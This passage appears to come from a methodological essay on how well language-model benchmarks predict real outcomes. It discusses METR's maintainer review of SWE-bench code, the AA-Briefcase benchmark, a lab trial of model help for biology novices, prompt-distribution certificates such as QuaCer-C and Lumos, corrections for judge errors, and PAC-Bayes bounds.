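$$b_j = L f_j + e_j, \qquad f_j = w \ln n_j + \varepsilon_j.$$

The table of numbers $L$ records how much each task depends on each capability, and $w$ records how much each capability grows with model size. The term $e_j$ accounts for quirks of individual tasks, such as a confusing answer format, and $\varepsilon_j$ accounts for differences in capability that model size does not explain. Kearns first transforms the scores so that performance follows an S-shaped curve that starts at the level of random guessing and flattens out near 100%.

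Earlier researchers had used only the first equation, without the transformation, and found one dominant capability, which some compared to human general intelligence. When Kearns repeated their method, one capability accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and it was closely related to model size. With the full model, the three largest capabilities accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. He concludes that the general capability was a proxy for model size.

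His own results suggest that the S-shaped curve, rather than the inclusion of model size, broke up the general capability. A version with the curve but without model size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). Including size did improve the measures of fit that penalise complicated models.

Kearns also left out each task in turn and predicted the top fifth of its scores from the capabilities estimated on the other 18. The average squared error was 1.16 on the transformed scale, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone. The improvement on the earlier method was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from one task.

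Even a clear improvement would only have shown that puzzle scores predict other puzzle scores. Kearns acknowledges that the tasks are contrived and bear little resemblance to real situations. This type of analysis can help identify what a set of tests has in common, but it needs data from outside the tests to show that the common element matters at work.

Data on what people prefer are not quite enough either. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) compared models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles with their ratings on LMArena, where people choose between models' replies. Models that did better on one did not always do better on the other. Dhar and colleagues take this as evidence that intelligence tests predict usefulness poorly. But results from tests of different things would be expected to differ somewhat, and people can prefer a reply that turns out to be wrong.

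### Where the points go

A model can do worse at work than on a test for several reasons. The inputs may be different, or the model may lack information that the test supplied. The people who receive the work may apply a stricter standard than the test's judge. Results at work also depend on how a person asks the questions and acts on the answers. The table uses invented numbers to show how an office could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time.

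| What the office measures | Success rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark questions | 90% | |
| The office's own questions, with all the relevant documents | 80% | −10 |
| The same questions, without documents that staff tend to leave out | 68% | −12 |
| The same answers, counting only those fit to send to a client | 50% | −18 |
| Staff ask the questions and decide what to do with the answers | 55% | +5 |

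Someone who saw only the 90% and the 55% could not tell which problem to fix. Better document search would address the third row, but it would not help when an answer is correct but unfit to send. The last change is positive here because staff catch some mistakes and ask again, but it might be negative with less experienced staff.

The size of each change also depends on the order. If staff had been involved from the start, they might have noticed a missing document and attached it, and the drop from missing documents would then have been less than 12 points.

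### The same code under a stricter standard

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the research organisation METR, comes close to isolating the effect of the grading standard by replacing the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified with human reviewers. PRs, or pull requests, are proposed changes to a project's code. Maintainers, who are responsible for the code, review them and decide whether to merge them into the main version. METR asked four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark to review 296 changes written by five AI models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in mid-2024, to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in the second half of 2025.

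Maintainers can disagree about what counts as good code, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The reviewers did not know who or what had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, and METR used that figure as its baseline, so a model with an approval rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 34/68, or 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' success rates were on average 24.2 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the changes than when automatic tests did. Without the adjustment, the difference was 34.9 points. Together, these figures imply that the maintainers approved a little under 40% of the AI changes that had passed the tests.

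The baseline is uncertain because it comes from just 47 changes, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. A 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the baseline runs from about 53% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between roughly 15 and 30 points. Some reviewers may also have recognised the human changes, which would make the baseline too high and the gap too large. Neither problem seems big enough to remove the gap.

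The maintainers rejected some changes for poor code quality, such as ignoring the project's conventions. They rejected others because the code broke something else or did not fix the problem. Only the rejections for quality reflect a stricter standard. The others were for errors that the automatic tests missed, which would matter even to someone who only needed a script to work for one afternoon.

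METR also tried a more lenient measure, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The adjusted scores were still about half the automatic test scores, so maintainers' strictness about final details cannot explain the whole gap.

The automatic tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* attributes this to developers having written the tests to check one particular change. To look for such cases, METR gave the maintainers 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. The maintainers found a wrongly rejected solution for only one problem. Correcting for this rate barely affected the results.

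The models had one attempt each and received no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects better prompting to resolve many of the maintainers' complaints. METR also told the maintainers not to reject a change for lacking its own tests, which made their reviews more lenient.

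An approval rate is closer to a real outcome than a test score is, but the project also cares about time. Suppose a developer needs 60 minutes to write a change and 20 minutes to review one from a model. If 40% of the model's changes are acceptable and the developer rewrites the rest from scratch, the average time is

$$20 + 0.6 \times 60 = 56 \text{ minutes},$$

which saves almost nothing. If reviewing takes 30 minutes, the average rises to 66 minutes and the model slows the developer down. In an earlier study, METR had found that experienced open-source developers were slower when they used the AI tools of early 2025, even though leading models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. METR thinks the maintainers' verdicts make that result slightly less surprising.

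The maintainers reviewed the same code that the tests were run on, so different inputs cannot explain the gap. But the benchmark's tasks are unusually small. The human solutions in this sample changed about 17 lines of code on average, compared with over 500 in an earlier METR review of harder tasks. A developer who asks for changes of over 500 lines would need separate evidence.

### Information spread over hundreds of files

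Most benchmark questions come with everything needed to answer them, whereas an employee may have to find out from an old email that the client wants the figures in euros. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tries to reproduce this problem. It has 91 tasks across four invented business projects, each lasting several weeks, with nearly 2,000 source files. The files contain more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages, some of which contradict each other. People with experience in data science, product management and corporate strategy wrote the tasks, which ask for work such as financial models and board presentations.

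Each task has a list of pass-or-fail checks. At the launch in June 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, passed every check on about three of the 91 tasks (3%). On 31 tasks, no model passed more than half of the checks.

The 3% comes from strict scoring, because a single mistake fails the whole task, as with an all-wordings score. The launch article also gives no score for human professionals. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human-written code that their own projects had already merged, so an experienced consultant might not pass every check either.

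The results give some evidence about missing context. Artificial Analysis identified the smallest set of files that a model must read to pass each check. The stronger models passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the instructions and about 40% of those that needed five or more files. Weaker models' pass rates fell more. But checks that need many files may also require harder reasoning, so the number of files might not explain the whole difference. An experimenter could test this by giving the model the relevant files and asking it to do the same work.

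Weaker models often missed relevant files or produced nothing usable, while stronger models more often did the work but overlooked some of the requirements, including ones buried in the files. A busy manager could easily miss these omissions because the document looks finished.

AA-Briefcase is still a benchmark. The tasks are fixed, and no company made a decision based on the results. A model also starts each task without its own work from earlier weeks and cannot ask a colleague which of two contradictory emails is right, which could make the test harder than the corresponding job. The test may be easier in other ways, since someone has already divided the project into tasks and written instructions for each.

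### Novices in a biology laboratory

In the code review, METR's maintainers judged the models' work directly, but often a model only gives advice, and the outcome depends on what a person does with it. Leading models have outperformed experts on benchmarks about laboratory procedures, which has raised concern that they could help untrained people carry out dangerous work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether access to such models helps novices in a real laboratory.

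They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them all four hours of training in using language models before assigning them at random to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added towards the end. Between June and August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks without guidance. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

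The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Of the 77 people with access to models, 4 completed it (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead.

There were too few successes to conclude from this result that the models were useless. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models either cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

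Other outcomes looked better for the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance. Among those who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant (79.7% against 62.5%), but excluding dropouts loses some of the protection of random assignment. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, the researchers also pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

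The trial therefore supports a modest but very uncertain benefit, rather smaller than someone might have guessed from the benchmarks. But a benchmark score is the share of questions a model answers correctly, while the trial measures how much better people do with the model than with their other sources. A model with perfect answers would make no difference if everyone could find the same answers online.

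Hong and colleagues suggest that novices had trouble getting good help from the models. Benchmark questions are written by experts who use the right technical terms, but a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Participants became less convinced over time that the models were helping. Two in five of those with access to models never uploaded a picture of their work, and heavier users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling equipment is easier to learn from a video.

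Poor questions were part of the problem, but in the DNA task the models also often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with access to models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

The published comparison is not enough to tell the two explanations apart. Experts could do that by marking the models' replies in the chat records right or wrong. If most replies were wrong, the benchmark questions were probably easier than the ones that came up in the laboratory. If most were right and people still failed, people had trouble understanding the advice or carrying it out.

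### Newer models and slower studies

By October 2026, even the newest models in the code and laboratory studies were about a year old. An evaluator can run a benchmark on the day a model comes out, but Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks in the laboratory and published their results six months later. Anyone who cites such a study against a current model can expect to be told that newer models have closed the gap.

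The reply is plausible. METR says more recent models might get different results, and the improvement it saw from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mainly in code quality, one of the maintainers' main complaints. Hong and colleagues point to newer biology tools that make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, and they expect people to get better at using models.

METR's data don't show whether the gap between success rates judged by automatic tests and by maintainers is closing. Across all five models, the adjusted success rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly when maintainers judged the code than when automatic tests did, so the gap appeared to be widening. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the estimate fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with anything from the gap shrinking by about 20 points a year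 to it growing by about 28. The gap in points must also eventually shrink if automatic test scores approach 100% and maintainers approve more of the code. That could happen without any change in how far passing a test can be trusted on harder problems.

Newer models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 have since pushed Claude Fable 5 out of the top 15 on the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*. But the leaderboard ranks models by Elo, a relative rating that combines the checks with head-to-head comparisons of the models' work. Like other rankings, it doesn't show whether the best model now passes every check on 3% of the tasks or 30%.

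Benchmark makers can also narrow the gap between score and outcome by changing the test. Artificial Analysis now runs a coding benchmark, FrontierCode-AA 2.0, that grades changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. If its grades match real maintainers' decisions, its scores should predict acceptance better than scores from automatic tests alone. Someone would still have to check that they match, and check again if maintainers' standards change, which METR thinks may happen as AI writes more of the code.

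The code study would be fairly easy to repeat with each new model, because the problems are already chosen and the maintainers only have to read the new solutions. The laboratory trial is much harder to repeat, because people who have spent eight weeks learning the techniques are no longer novices. Each new generation of models would need new participants and another eight weeks.

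## Certificates for a specified distribution of prompts

A statistical bound requires a random sample from a stated population, and few benchmarks have either. One remedy is to define the population with a program that can generate a very large family of prompts. An evaluator runs the program a few hundred times with random choices and counts how often the model answers correctly. The Clopper–Pearson method then gives a confidence interval for the model's success rate over all the prompts the program could have generated.

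The program is the specification, and it also fixes how often each prompt occurs.

### From a graph of facts to a question

Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2024), in *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*, built a system of this kind called QuaCer-C, which they later renamed LLMCert-C. It starts from a knowledge graph, which stores facts as entities (nodes) joined by labelled relations. One of their graphs, Wikidata5m, has about five million nodes, each with a Wikipedia page. The system turns it into questions as follows:

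1. The evaluator picks a starting node, such as the television character Chandler Bing, and keeps it for the whole certificate.
2. The program follows a random path of relations from that node. One path leads to the actor who played him, Matthew Perry, and then to Perry's date of birth. The program rejects paths that could have more than one correct answer.
3. It turns the path into a question, choosing at random among the different names for each entity and relation.
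4. It adds text containing the facts needed, in random order, along with distracting text. In this example, the distraction could be a passage about a second actor who had played the same character.
5. It offers several answers, and a simple text-matching program checks whether the model chose the right one.

For each certificate, the system repeats steps 2 to 5 a total of 250 times. An average starting node allows about 3 quadrillion different questions, although many of them differ only in the names used. This large population does not widen the range, because the range's width depends on the number of prompts sampled.

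For medical questions, Chaudhary and colleagues used PrimeKG, a graph of about 17,000 diseases and 4 million relations. They wrote nine question patterns, such as which drug treats one disease but should not be given to patients with another. The program fills in the diseases and picks one of at least five phrasings.

The table shows results for six of the models, which date from 2024 and are now several generations old. Each range is an average of separate 95% ranges, one for each of 50 starting nodes or nine medical patterns. The fixed lists had 50 questions per starting node or pattern, with no distractions or variation in names.

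| Model | Wikipedia: fixed list | Plain | With distractions | Medicine: fixed list | Plain | With distractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87% | 80–89% | 64–75% | 100% | 97–100% | 92–98% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 80–89% | 62–74% | 99% | 97–100% | 85–95% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 81% | 72–83% | 43–56% | 99% | 96–99% | 89–96% |
| Phi-3 (14B) | 63% | 54–66% | 33–45% | 98% | 93–98% | 75–85% |
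| Llama (11B) | 61% | 50–63% | 33–45% | 97% | 91–97% | 84–92% |
| Llama (1B) | 38% | 30–41% | 22–33% | 48% | 43–56% | 39–52% |

Every model did worse with distractions. On the Wikipedia questions, the drop was about 15 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 28 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. It was smaller on the medical questions, where several of the ranges overlap, although the paper's summary suggests that none do. The distracting text may not explain the whole drop, because in the harder version the program also shuffles the text and puts the distracting entities among the answer options. A model that guesses between plausible options would do worse even if it ignored the extra passages.

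The table gives only limited support for Chaudhary and colleagues' conclusion that fixed lists inflate performance. The fixed lists contained no distractions, and their scores nearly always fall inside the range for plain questions. The scores look inflated only when compared with results for distracting questions. On these results, a certificate improves on a fixed list mainly by stating a population and giving a range.

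The choice of population changes which model looks better. Phi-3 and the 11-billion-parameter Llama are almost level on the fixed medical list, but Llama is about eight points ahead when there are distractions. Their ranges just touch, but each model's average comes from 2,250 answers, enough to show that a gap this large is not sampling noise.

An average range does not certify the success rate for any one starting node. Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate on questions about Chandler Bing could be much lower than its average range of 64–75%. Each of the 50 separate ranges also has a confidence level of only 95%, so two or three of them might miss the true rate.

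The certificate also covers only one way of prompting the model. Telling a small Phi-3 model to work step by step raised its range on plain questions by 11 points. The main results give Gemini 1.5 Flash a range of 72–83% on plain Wikipedia questions, but an appendix gives 46–58%. The paper does not explain the difference, which may come from an earlier version of the specification. If so, a small revision to the program moved the result by far more than the width of either range.

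The peer-reviewed version of the paper is titled *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (2026), but the bound is on correct answers, regardless of how the model reaches them. For example, a model that already knows Matthew Perry's date of birth can answer a question about it without reading the text.

### Lumos and the two diseases

Evaluators used to write a separate program for each property they wanted to certify. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language with the common parts built in, including commands for drawing from a graph at random, calling the model and the judge, and calculating the range.

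One example rewrites the medical certificate in Lumos. The program draws a drug from PrimeKG, say metoprolol, then a disease that the drug treats, such as hypertension, and one for which it is contraindicated, such as asthma. It puts both diseases into a template to make the question "Which drug treats hypertension and is contraindicated for asthma?" It looks up every other drug in the graph that fits both conditions, so that it doesn't offer one of them as a wrong option. It then draws three wrong options, adds background text, puts the question to the model and checks the answer. The program repeats this process 1,000 times.

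The paper reports no new medical results. Suppose, though, that a model got 900 of the 1,000 questions right. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate would be about 88% to 92%. That rate is an average over all the questions the program could ask, weighted by how often it asks them, so the model could still fail every question about metoprolol.

The person who writes the program chooses those proportions, and they matter as much as the office's mix of routine and difficult questions did. A model that is weak on rarely prescribed drugs would have a lower success rate if the program drew every drug equally often than if it drew each drug as often as doctors prescribe it. Each certificate would be correct for its own specification.

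The range also depends on every run being independent and working the same way. Lumos therefore requires that judges and other tools keep no memory between runs and do not change during the test. The guarantee would not hold if a company updated its model halfway through.

The new results include tests of two models that answer questions about images. The program simulates a road scene and asks a yes-or-no question about it, 200 times for each combination of question and weather. When asked whether a right turn was possible, Qwen2-VL-7B answered correctly in 78–88% of scenes in clear weather and only 3–10% in heavy rain. A sample of 200 is plenty to establish a difference this large.

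Chaudhary and colleagues call the failures in the rain unsafe. The road in these scenes is always clear, so the specification counts only "yes" as correct, and a model that always said "yes" would get a perfect score. In the example they publish, the model advises against turning because visibility is poor, as a cautious driver might. The count of wrong answers is sound, but the sampling does not show that those answers are unsafe.

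### Ranges too wide for a decision

Other results in the Lumos paper are much less precise. In one set of tests, small models continued text from old company emails, and the researchers estimated the probability that a model would not reveal a private email address. For one ordinary prompt, the range for Llama-3.2-3B was 8% to 100%. This is too wide to show whether the model meets a 99% requirement, since the model could usually leak the address or never leak it.

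Part of the interval's width comes from BEAVER, a program that computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's reply to a given prompt contains a leak. These bounds can be far apart, and sampling more prompts does not narrow the gap.

The rest comes from using only 50 samples. The observations here are probabilities instead of right-or-wrong marks, so the researchers used a different bound, the empirical Bernstein method. Its margin has one part that depends on how much the observations vary and another that does not. For $n$ samples, with a 2.5% chance of error at each end of the range, the second part is

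$$\frac{7\ln(2/0.025)}{3(n-1)} = \frac{7 \times 4.38}{3 \times 49} \approx 0.21.$$

The margin is therefore at least 21 points, even if all 50 observations are identical. Reducing that minimum to one point would take more than 1,000 observations.

On ordinary prompts, the range for Qwen3-4B was 79–100% in six of the ten cases, 78–100% in a seventh, and 0–21% in the other three. These ranges are about as narrow as 50 samples allow, and they separate the prompts on which the model mostly protects the address from those on which it mostly does not. The average over all ten, 55–76%, overlaps none of the individual ranges.

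Right-or-wrong marks allow tighter ranges, but the sample size still limits what they can certify. If a model answers all 50 prompts correctly, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on its success rate is 93%. If it answers all 250 correctly, the bound is 98.5%. QuaCer-C used 250 samples, so it could not certify a 99% success rate for any model.

### When the judge makes mistakes

A simple program can mark multiple-choice answers reliably, but evaluators often use another language model to judge open-ended replies. The Lumos paper acknowledges that its certificates depend on the judge's accuracy and leaves building better judges to other researchers.

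Suppose a judge flags 5% of a model's outputs as failures. The evaluators know from earlier checks that it misses 20% of real failures and wrongly flags 2% of good outputs. If the true failure rate is $r$, then

$$0.05 = 0.80\,r + 0.02\,(1-r), \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{0.05-0.02}{0.80-0.02} \approx 0.038.$$

In 10,000 outputs, there would be about 385 failures. The judge would catch 308 of them and wrongly flag 192 good outputs, making 500 flags in total. The true failure rate is about 3.8%, lower than the 5% of outputs flagged, even though the judge misses one failure in five.

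The estimate depends heavily on the judge's false-alarm rate, because good outputs far outnumber bad ones. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of good outputs instead of 2%, the same 5% of outputs flagged would imply a failure rate of 5.1%. If it wrongly flagged 3%, the failure rate would be 2.6%. Evaluators therefore have to allow for uncertainty about the judge as well as the model.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for doing this. People label a small random sample of outputs, and the judge labels the same ones. Comparing the two sets of labels gives estimates of $t$, the share of failures the judge catches, and $f$, the share of good outputs it wrongly flags. The judge then labels a much larger sample by itself.

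Suppose the evaluators want to show that the failure rate is below a tolerance $\alpha$. They first calculate what share of outputs the judge would flag if the model were exactly at the limit:

$$\alpha' = f + (t-f)\,\alpha.$$

For a tolerance of 5%, this is 0.02 + 0.78 × 0.05, or 5.9%. They then subtract a safety margin, which depends on the number of outputs the judge labelled ($n_J$) and the number of failures ($n_1$) and good outputs ($n_0$) that people found in the small sample. For a 5% risk of wrongly approving a model, the threshold is

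$$c = \alpha' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n_J} + \frac{\alpha^2\, t(1-t)}{n_1} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2 f(1-f)}{n_0}}.$$

The model passes if the judge flags a smaller share of outputs than $c$. Suppose the judge labels 10,000 outputs and flags 5% of them, while people label 1,000 and find 38 failures. The threshold $c$ is then about 4.93%, so the model narrowly fails, even though its estimated failure rate is 3.8%.

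The 1,000 human labels alone would have been enough. With 38 failures in 1,000, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure rate is just under 5%. Adding 10,000 judge labels made the test less able to approve a good model, because the corrected test uses the human labels only to measure the judge's accuracy, not to estimate the failure rate directly.

Feng and colleagues prove when the judge is worth having. With large samples, and a true failure rate of $r$, their test approves good models more often than human labels alone if and only if

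$$(t-f)^2 > \frac{1}{r(1-r)}\left[\frac{\alpha^2\, t(1-t)}{r} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2 f(1-f)}{1-r}\right].$$

In the example, the left side is 0.61 and the right side is 0.78, so the judge does not help. If the judge wrongly flagged only 1% of good outputs, the two sides would be 0.62 and 0.53, and it would help.

Prediction-powered inference, an existing method, uses the human labels both to correct the judge and to estimate the failure rate. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, it usually approved more of the good models than their own method did. They defend their method by arguing that it reports the judge's error rates, which helps evaluators choose a judge.

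The test held the rate of wrongful approvals to about 5% in experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe replies, all with small models. The theorem behind it is a little weaker than the paper's abstract suggests, because it limits the rate to 5% plus terms that shrink as the samples grow. According to the paper, the approximation may also be poor for rare failures or very small human-labelled samples. If people labelled only 100 outputs in the example, they would find about four failures, which is far too few to tell whether the judge misses 20% of failures or half.

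The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in both samples. A judge checked on short factual answers may miss more failures in long medical advice, so the human-labelled sample has to come from the same distribution as the rest. The method treats the human labels as correct, which is harder to defend when people disagree about what counts as a failure.

### Are the generated prompts like real ones?

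None of this makes a certificate relevant to anyone's work. A million questions from the Lumos medical program would give a very narrow range for a model's accuracy on a kind of question that doctors seldom ask. A doctor treating someone with hypertension and asthma wants a drug that treats the first and is safe with the second, whereas the program asks for one that the patient should avoid. The program's questions also come with four options and a passage containing the answer, which the doctor's question lacks.

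Generated questions can also be wrong. In *GraphCert* (2026), a language model wrote training questions from knowledge graphs, and an automatic check rejected 36% of those about healthcare. QuaCer-C's templates make mistakes less likely, but its answer key is only as accurate as the graph. If PrimeKG lacks the fact that a drug treats a disease, the program may list that drug as a wrong option and penalise a model for choosing it.

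Realistic inputs are even harder to specify for agents. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) applies the same kind of bound to an agent's choice of a single tool, using 1,000 trials, and states that the bound holds "under a declared distribution". In a longer task, each choice affects what the agent sees next, so the inputs to later choices may not follow the distribution the evaluator declared for the first.

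Anyone relying on a certificate therefore has to argue that the program's prompts resemble real ones. The best evidence would be a random sample of real questions with marked answers. If the certified range is 92–98% but the model gets 80% of several hundred real questions right, the specification represents real use poorly.

The program is still useful to someone who has those marked questions, because it can test the next model without anyone marking the answers by hand. It can also produce as many questions as needed about rare diseases, which might appear only once or twice in a sample of real questions. For one model and common questions, they probably would not need the program, since they could calculate a bound directly from the real questions.

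Defenders of specifications can also reply that a fixed list has the same problem, but less visibly. People who cite a benchmark score usually have a wider population in mind, but the list doesn't define it. When the distribution is specified by a program, a critic can point to the line that is wrong and propose a better one.

For example, the medical program printed in the Lumos paper's appendix mistakenly puts the correct drug first every time because it never shuffles the options. A model that always answered "A" would get every question right, and its certified success rate would be close to 100%. The background text also covers only the correct drug and the two diseases, so a model might find the answer by matching names. No published result depends on this version, and QuaCer-C shuffles its options. Adding a shuffle to the Lumos program would take a line or two.

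This argument seems right, though it supports publishing specifications more than trusting any particular one. Another advantage is that a program can draw a second sample from exactly the same population, provided nobody changes the graph or the tools. The team that rebuilt ImageNet's test set could not do this, even though it followed the original procedure closely.

However, publishing the program lets developers run it and train on millions of questions from the same templates. The evaluator's fresh sample would still give a valid range, because the developer cannot know which questions it will contain. But the model might have improved only on the templates, and the evaluator would need a new comparison with real questions to find out.

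## Bounds from the simplicity of the trained model

All the bounds so far require examples that were not used to train the model. Setting these aside leaves fewer for training, which is a problem when labels are scarce. A hospital with 792 conversations labelled by doctors might want to train on all of them, but a model's score on its own training data is normally weak evidence of how it will perform on unseen inputs, because a flexible enough model can memorise the answers.

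In learning theory, the examples used to train a model can also support a guarantee about it. If training could have produced only a limited number of models, and the one it produced fits many examples, the fit is unlikely to be luck.

### Too few models to fit by luck

Suppose a developer adapts an existing model with an update that takes 80 bits to write down, and the adapted model gets 10% of 792 training examples wrong. There are $2^{80}$ possible updates, or about $10^{24}$. If an update gives the model a true error rate of 30%, the chance that the model gets only 10% of 792 random examples wrong is at most about 1 in $10^{40}$. Even if all $10^{24}$ updates were this bad, the chance that any of them would do so well is at most about 1 in $10^{16}$. The developer can therefore rule out a true error rate of 30%, whatever procedure picked the update.

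A true error rate of 20% is harder to exclude. A single update with that error rate would look this good at most once in about 4 trillion samples, but with $10^{24}$ updates to choose from, one could easily do so by chance.

This is the union bound for a fixed list of models, except that the list now contains every model the training could have produced. The margin can differ from model to model, and *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof of this general version. Let $R(h)$ be the true error rate of a model $h$ and $\hat R(h)$ its error rate on $n$ i.i.d. training examples. Each possible model gets a weight $P(h)$ before anyone sees the data, and the weights add up to at most 1.

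1. For one fixed model, Hoeffding's inequality says that the true error rate exceeds the observed one by $t$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2nt^2}$.
2. Give each model its own margin $t(h)$, chosen so that this probability equals $\delta P(h)$, where $\delta$ is the total chance of failure that the evaluator will accept.
3. The chance that any model exceeds its margin is at most the sum of all the $\delta P(h)$, which is at most $\delta$.

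Solving step 2 for the margin gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model on the list satisfies

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

Since this holds for all the models at once, it holds for the one that training selects.

The usual way to set the weights is by description length. Fix a code in which no codeword is the beginning of another, and let $L(h)$ be the number of bits it uses for model $h$. The weights $2^{-L(h)}$ then add up to at most 1, and $\ln(1/P(h))$ becomes $L(h)\ln 2$. For the 80-bit update, at 95% confidence, the margin is

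$$\sqrt{\frac{80\ln 2 + \ln 20}{2\times 792}} \approx 0.192,$$

so the true error rate is at most 29.2%.

"Simple" here means only that the model has a short description in a chosen code. A person may still find the model impossible to understand. The developer has to choose the code before seeing the data, because a code chosen afterwards could give any particular model a one-bit description.

### Why older measures give vacuous bounds

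A network with a billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes 16 billion bits to describe. Reducing the margin to five percentage points would take about 2.2 trillion independent labelled examples.

Older bounds based on the VC dimension, rather than a count of bits, have much the same problem. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of inputs that a class of models can label in every possible way. Straight lines can split some sets of three points on a page into any two groups, but no set of four, so their VC dimension is 3. The bounds are useful only when the number of training examples is much larger than the VC dimension. Large networks can fit training sets with random labels, which suggests that their VC dimension is at least as large as the training set.

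Rademacher complexity uses the actual data. It attaches a random sign $\sigma_i$, either $+1$ or $-1$, to each example and measures how closely the errors of some model in the class can follow the signs:

$$\hat{\mathfrak R} = \mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\max_h \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\,\ell\big(h(x_i),y_i\big)\right].$$

As before, $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The bound adds twice the complexity to the observed error. If the class can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers, some model is wrong on exactly the examples with sign $+1$, which are half of them on average. The complexity is then 1/2, so the bound is at least 100% and does not restrict the error rate.

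Both measures depend on every model the network could have become. They give the same value whether the developer trains on real labels or random ones, although only the model trained on real labels will do well on new inputs. The weights $P(h)$ avoid this problem by allowing a smaller margin for some models than for others.

### The PAC-Bayes bound

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". PAC-Bayes theory, which David McAllester helped to establish in the late 1990s, extends the weighted bound from single models to random mixtures of them. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, use a version equivalent to the following. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the $n$ training examples, every distribution $Q$ over models satisfies

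$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2n}}{\delta}}{n}.$$

The symbols mean:

- $P$, the prior, is a distribution over models that someone fixes without looking at the examples. It does not have to express anyone's real beliefs.
- $Q$, the posterior, is a distribution over models that may depend on the examples in any way.
- $\hat R(Q)$ and $R(Q)$ are the observed and true error rates, averaged over models drawn from $Q$.
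- $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when $Q$ favours models to which $P$ gave little weight.
- $\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$ is the same divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities $q$ and $p$.

The bound on $R(Q)$ is the largest error rate that satisfies the inequality. Developers normally deploy a single model $h$, in which case $Q$ puts all its weight on $h$ and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ reduces to $\ln(1/P(h))$. The bound is then close to the finite-class bound but tighter when errors are rare, much as Clopper and Pearson's method is tighter than Hoeffding's.

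Lamb and colleagues do not fix the length of the update in advance, so the code must also state the length, which turns 80 bits into 91. For 792 examples and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is

$$\frac{91\ln 2 + \ln 836}{792} = \frac{63.1 + 6.7}{792} \approx 0.088.$$

With an observed error of 10%, the bound puts the true error rate at 26.9% at most. The table compares this with other bounds for the same observed error. The last row uses a separate sample of examples that the developer did not train on.

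| Bound | 792 examples | 300,567 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-class, length fixed at 80 bits | 29.2% | 11.0% |
| PAC-Bayes, length not fixed | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| Held-out sample, same kl formula | 12.8% | 10.1% |

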